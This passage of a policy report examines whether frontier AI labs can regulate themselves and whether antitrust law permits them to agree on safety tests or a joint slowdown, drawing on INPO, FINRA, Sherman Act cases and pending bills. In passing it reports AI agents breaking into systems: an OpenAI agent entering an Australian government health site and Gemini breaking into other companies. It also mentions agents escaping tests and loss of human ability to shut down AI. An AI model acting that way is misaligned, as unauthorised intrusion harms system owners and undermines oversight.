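A small membership helps but is clearly not enough, since the fission pact needed only a few laboratories. Shared blame was not enough for Responsible Care. INPO had both, along with frequent inspections and a regulator that could close a plant. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which summarises King's research, likewise finds that effective schemes rely on outside coercion and impartial checks, and adds that they can revise their own rules.

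The small number of American labs favors self-regulation. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, too few for anyone like Madoff to hide among, though each would be powerful enough to resist the body. But TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that Hassabis wants his standards to apply to every frontier model but does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to its tests. If a strong foreign lab refused, it could have the same effect as Joliot-Curie's refusal.

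Labs bear some of the consequences of one another's accidents. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health website, Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate for every frontier AI company operating there, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage the entire industry's reputation. But it argues that this gives each lab a reason to spend too little on safety, because a lab that pays for extra safety gets only part of the benefit.

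AI labs are harder to inspect than nuclear power stations. INPO's teams know from decades of experience what a well-run reactor looks like, and the reactor does not change much between visits. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that there is no settled science of testing frontier models and that a certificate can go out of date when the model changes. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, but the top two are not yet feasible, including the one that could rule out serious deception by the company. An AI body with early access to every lab's models would also hold secrets that FINRA never has, which would make it a prime target for spies.

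A voluntary AI body would lack FINRA's power to put a member out of business. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the result of such governance as "a floor that binds only the signatories". Hassabis's original proposal would eventually have solved this. Labs would at first have submitted models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but once the tests had been shown to work, labs would have had to pass them to sell in the United States. Without government backing, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could not impose that requirement.

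Self-regulation by AI labs could still gain state backing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models. None has become law. If one did, labs might have better reason to cooperate with a self-regulatory body, as utilities had with INPO because the NRC backed it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Bill Reilly, co-chair of the White House commission, considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, and he too wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation.

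### Rivalry over the product

The greatest difference between labs and nuclear utilities is that labs compete for customers, while most utilities in 1979 had a monopoly in their own area. An engineer from one utility could help another avoid a shutdown without losing customers. Safety also paid, because an unplanned shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to the INPO executive Jeff Place, and a plant that runs smoothly sells more electricity. The new reactor companies, which do compete with each other, have been much slower to join INPO.

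Competition weakens labs' incentive to police one another, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an accident at one of five labs leads to new rules and frightened customers that cost each of the other four $20 billion. The lab responsible also loses $60 billion of business, and the other four pick up $10 billion of it each. Each of the four is still $10 billion worse off, so it has a financial reason to prevent the accident. That reason is half as strong as it would be for a utility that faced the same $20 billion loss but couldn't take the customers. If the new rules and frightened customers cost each of the four only $8 billion, each would come out $2 billion ahead. A lab that advertises its caution might gain even more.

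Brokers compete fiercely too, and Thomas argues that compulsory membership solves the problem because no firm can win business by escaping the rules. Compulsory membership would probably also work for AI labs' testing, incident reports and security. But FINRA's rules govern how brokers treat their customers and don't stop the best firms from improving, whereas an agreement to slow down AI would limit how quickly labs could improve the products they sell.

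So the nuclear example is most useful for dangers that also hurt the lab itself, such as stolen models or agents that escape from a test. Labs could inspect one another's test environments as utilities inspect one another's control rooms, and a lab that learned to contain its agents would avoid public embarrassment. For limits on capability, the fission case is a closer comparison, because whoever goes ahead stands to gain a great deal and there is no penalty for refusing the limits.

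Even the biologists found restraint harder when they were competing for a major result. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing others to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified for such work. The researchers said they destroyed the resulting material and started again with approved DNA. NIH's rules bound only institutions that took its money, so Genentech, the private company that helped to win the race to make human insulin in 1978, was free to ignore them, though it said it followed them.

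## When antitrust law limits cooperation on safety

Congress allows brokers to make rules for one another through FINRA, but AI labs have no such permission. American antitrust law may forbid some agreements among labs to slow down, because such agreements would reduce competition.

### How the Sherman Act treats agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also covers only agreements, so a lab that slows down alone does not violate it, even if it hopes its rivals will follow.

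Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, or in themselves, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Once a plaintiff has proved such an agreement, the court doesn't ask why the companies made it. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it, such as a better or cheaper product.

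Customers who win an antitrust case recover three times their losses, and each company in the conspiracy can be liable for the whole amount. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 million people subscribe to AI models and a jury decides that an illegal slowdown reduced the value of each subscription by $1 a month for a year. The loss is $600 million, the award is $1.8 billion, and one lab could have to pay all of it. State attorneys general can also sue, and the federal government can prosecute flagrant violations as crimes.

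### Four agreements that labs might make

If a lab discovers that criminals can trick its model into helping with a weapon, warning its rivals is almost certainly lawful. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that antitrust law was not a roadblock to sharing information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that they meant technical details such as the signature of an attack, not prices, costs or strategic plans. The lab would take on more legal risk if it also told rivals when it planned to release the repaired model.

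Agreeing on a common test is usually lawful too, because each lab still decides what to sell. But the test could shut a competitor out of the market. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that the American Gas Association, whose members included rival manufacturers, had unfairly refused its burner a seal of approval, and that gas companies would not supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Labs could lower this risk by publishing their test, letting any developer take it and having an outside party grade it.

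An agreement not to release a model until it passes the test is harder to defend, since each lab gives up its freedom to sell when it likes. A court might treat the delay as a reasonable part of joint testing, or as a limit on output. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) gives a realistic example. American labs could slow foreign copying by first offering powerful models only to trusted customers, but if several labs have similar models, a copier needs access to only one. The labs would therefore have to restrict access together, which could resemble an illegal limit on output.

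A court would be most likely to condemn an agreement to limit training, because it commits direct competitors to improving their products more slowly. The law already treats slower innovation as a harm. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. Under the per se rule, it would not matter that the labs wanted to make AI safer, whereas the carmakers' alleged pact made cars dirtier. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks labs would face much less antitrust risk if they agreed to invest jointly in safety research and each set its own development timetable.

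The legal risk of a pause also depends on how it is arranged. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which every lab pauses work on similar models if one model fails a test for dangerous abilities. The antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead compares several versions in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). He finds little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, and the most risk if the labs make a formal agreement. The risk falls in between if each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses, although one lab's failure would still delay another lab's product.

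Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but Felstead points out that they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. For example, a pact in which named labs all start slowing down on the same day would solve much of the problem of trust between them, but it would also provide most of what a plaintiff needs to make a case.

### Why a safety motive may not help

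The National Society of Professional Engineers banned competitive bidding in its code of ethics, so members could not discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, shoddy work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court did not have to decide whether low bids made bridges less safe, because Congress had chosen competition and engineers could not exempt themselves on the grounds that competition was bad for the public.

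Labs that defended a joint slowdown would make much the same argument, that competition leads companies to build dangerous products. But they could point out that the engineers' ban covered every project, however simple, while a pause could apply only to models that failed a particular test. The danger from AI also falls largely on people who aren't the labs' customers, and Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for that reason.

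The Court did leave room for rules that help competition work. Labs could argue that a common test lets buyers compare products and rewards the safer developer. That is a good defence of a shared test but a weak defence of a limit on training, which gives buyers no information and delays the products they could buy.

Most antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought existing law could separate real safety work from collusion, but one thought the engineers' case might prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. A lab's lawyers have to account for that uncertainty in their advice, and even a lab that expected to win might prefer to avoid years in court.

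### How European law differs

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development". As in the United States, some agreements are unlawful because of their purpose and others because of their effects. But European law offers a defence that is in principle open to both kinds. Companies must show that their agreement improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes an EU regulation that is favourable to joint research between companies with complementary skills.

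This may give labs more room to argue for joint safety research, but probably not for a slowdown. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. European customers can usually recover only their actual losses, though the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An American waiver would not protect labs from the Commission if their slowdown affected customers in Europe.

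### Guidance and partial protection

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on when competitors could work together, saying that the guidelines relied on outdated policy and case law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026).

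When the old guidelines ended, the leading labs lost reassurance more than they lost permission to cooperate. The guidelines described "safety zones" where the agencies would normally leave companies alone, but the general zone covered only groups with up to 20% of a market, and no zone covered agreements that were illegal in themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would probably have exceeded the 20% limit, and a joint slowdown would have been excluded as illegal in itself.

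By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, suggested that existing law could allow safety cooperation and said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety, but neither agency appears to have issued any as of early December. Even with guidance, customers or states could still sue.

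The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of the project pay only actual damages if they lose. The law suits a planned project with a written contract, such as developing a test together, better than an urgent call between engineers. It excludes agreements to restrict output. A standards body can qualify too, but its protection does not extend to participating companies, so the labs' planned Standards Authority might be better protected than the labs themselves.

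Labs can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they carry it out. The department states in a letter whether it would challenge the plan, but its reply often takes months.

The little-noticed section 708 of the Defense Production Act already allows something close to an antitrust waiver. Under it, the president can start a voluntary agreement between competitors for national defence. The attorney general has to consult the FTC's chairman and find that nothing less restrictive would work. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* reports that President Trump has used the section twice in his second term, for munitions and nuclear energy. No published court decision has tested how far its protection extends. The larger obstacle is probably political, because the president would have to initiate a slowdown that he has publicly rejected.

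### The Schiff–Banks bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill for a new antitrust exemption on 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei called for a waiver. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about threats and agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI. Most descriptions of it emphasise the information sharing, especially about foreign labs that distil American models.

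The bill covers six kinds of danger:

1. Theft, distillation or military use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security.
2. Substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons.
3. Serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
4. A substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI.
5. AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of the first four dangers.
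6. Unauthorised access that creates any of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries.

Labs that want to slow down together would first have to tell the Justice Department which danger worries them and what they plan to restrict, but they would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. That could be hard for a lab that was short of chips or behind its rivals, because a joint delay would also help its business. The department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make the dangers worse overall, perhaps by letting a foreign lab take the lead.

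The bill sets no time limit on a delay and exempts the labs' notices from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might never learn that the leading labs had agreed to slow down. There are good reasons to hide details of a dangerous flaw, but publishing the start date, the companies involved and the general reason for the delay would reveal little to an attacker.

The Senate version, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Legislative Design* (2026). Neither it nor the House version appears to have left committee by early December 2026. Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The Senate's defence bill then stalled. If this Congress doesn't pass the exemption before it ends in early January,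 the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

The bill copies the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is due to expire on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has voted to extend the act to 2035 through the same defence bill.

| Route | Could it allow a joint slowdown? | Protection if customers sue |
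|---|---|---|
| New agency guidelines | Unlikely | None, though a court might find them persuasive |
| Justice Department review of a plan | Possibly, for that plan only | None |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | No | Rule of reason and, after notice, no triple damages |
| Defense Production Act | Yes, if the president initiates it | A defence if the labs keep to the agreement |
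| Schiff–Banks bill, not yet law | Yes, after notice | A defence if the labs prove their purpose |

### The request for a waiver

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that the government did not need to join the labs' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that he did not think the three needed a waiver to talk about it.

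Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because they were describing different things. Discussing dangers and tests is mostly lawful already. But Holland & Knight point out that Amodei's plan could also extend to limits on computing power, training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Those limits need legal protection, which a waiver for conversations might not provide. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

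Ferguson responded on 15 September, telling an audience in Washington that when companies want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He didn't name Anthropic and said he was giving his personal opinion, but The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* describes his remarks as the first public sign of the Trump administration's view. Biden-era officials were sceptical too. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said that laws against dangerous and defective products already applied to AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety work needed no exemption and that labs did not have to coordinate to make safe products.

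Kanter's second point is less convincing than his first, because a lab acting alone can make its own product safer but can't slow a race.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this makes subscriptions worth less. They ask for triple damages and an order for the companies to stop.

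According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret meetings. It alleges that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer, his rivals' replies as the acceptance and Lehane's remark as the confirmation. It presents Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

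The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also don't object to labs asking the government for regulation.

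An illegal agreement doesn't have to be secret or in writing, so it is no defence that the statements were public. But the plaintiffs need facts that suggest a real agreement, and executives can share a view without agreeing to act on it. The labs had not announced a common limit on the pace of development. The plaintiffs would also have to show that customers were harmed, which is difficult because the companies kept releasing better models throughout the autumn.

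The case has so far been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other labs and move to arbitration, a private alternative to court. A judge refused to separate it, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), published on 16 November. No court appears to have decided whether the labs made an illegal agreement.

If the court accepts that asking for a waiver is evidence of guilt, labs will have a reason to say less in public about coordination. That would be a poor result for anyone worried about cartels, since outsiders can criticise Amodei's plan only because he published it.

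### The charge that safety protects the leaders

Cohere's Aidan Gomez, who called the planned standards body a cartel, also objected to the waiver. He wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" could not be allowed to write the rules for such an important technology behind an antitrust waiver. Ferguson similarly worries that regulation only rich companies can afford would keep newcomers out, and that an exemption would let established companies stop competing with one another.

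Critics have historical reasons to worry. In the 1970s, executives at a leading maker of boiler parts, one of whom sat on a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, got the society to send a letter casting doubt on the safety of a competitor's device. The company's salesmen used the letter to discourage customers from buying the device. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable. The society existed to prevent boiler explosions, but people inside it used its authority to hurt a rival.

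A safety agreement can benefit the leading labs in two ways. First, a common test can keep out smaller competitors. If preparing for it costs $50 million, a lab with revenue of $50 billion will hardly notice, but a start-up may give up. Second, although a joint slowdown lets labs that haven't signed catch up, its members could save money on training while charging customers the same prices, which is much the same reason companies form ordinary cartels.

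Supporters of an exemption reply that the current uncertainty already favours big companies. Just Security points out that start-ups have fewer lawyers to review a proposed collaboration and that none belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whereas the Schiff–Banks bill would protect companies of any size. The article's writers support the bill and helped shape it. Felstead, who also wants clearer protection, opposes a general exemption and says any mechanism needs conditions that prevent ordinary collusion.

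Labs could design the agreement to answer much of the antitrust charge. They could have outsiders choose the tests, though Gomez would still have reason to ask who chose the outsiders. They could also help small developers pay for the tests and give every limit an expiry date. A joint slowdown would look less like a cartel if labs had to put the money they saved into safety research.

### Legal risk and excuses

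The legal risk seems to stop some useful work. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". He said distillation had helped to cut the American lead over foreign models from 12 to 18 months to four to six months. Labs have a strong commercial reason to stop rivals from copying their models, so fear of the law is a believable explanation for their not discussing countermeasures.

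Antitrust law is a less believable reason for silence when silence is also convenient for the lab. It did not stop Google from disclosing sooner that Gemini had broken into other companies. Nor does it stop a lab from publishing a danger it has found, hosting evaluators, giving the government longer to test a model or delaying its own training. Labs can also ask Congress to impose limits on all of them, and complying with those limits would not be a conspiracy. Just Security concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also hold back cooperation. In a statement released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI said that with legal protection companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

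It is easiest to tell whether a lab really wants to cooperate but fears a lawsuit when it has a specific plan. The lab can write down which companies would take part, what they would delay and for how long, and then ask the Justice Department to review the plan. No lab appears to have announced such a request, even though Woodward has offered a meeting. A refusal from the department would give the labs a much better case for an exemption.
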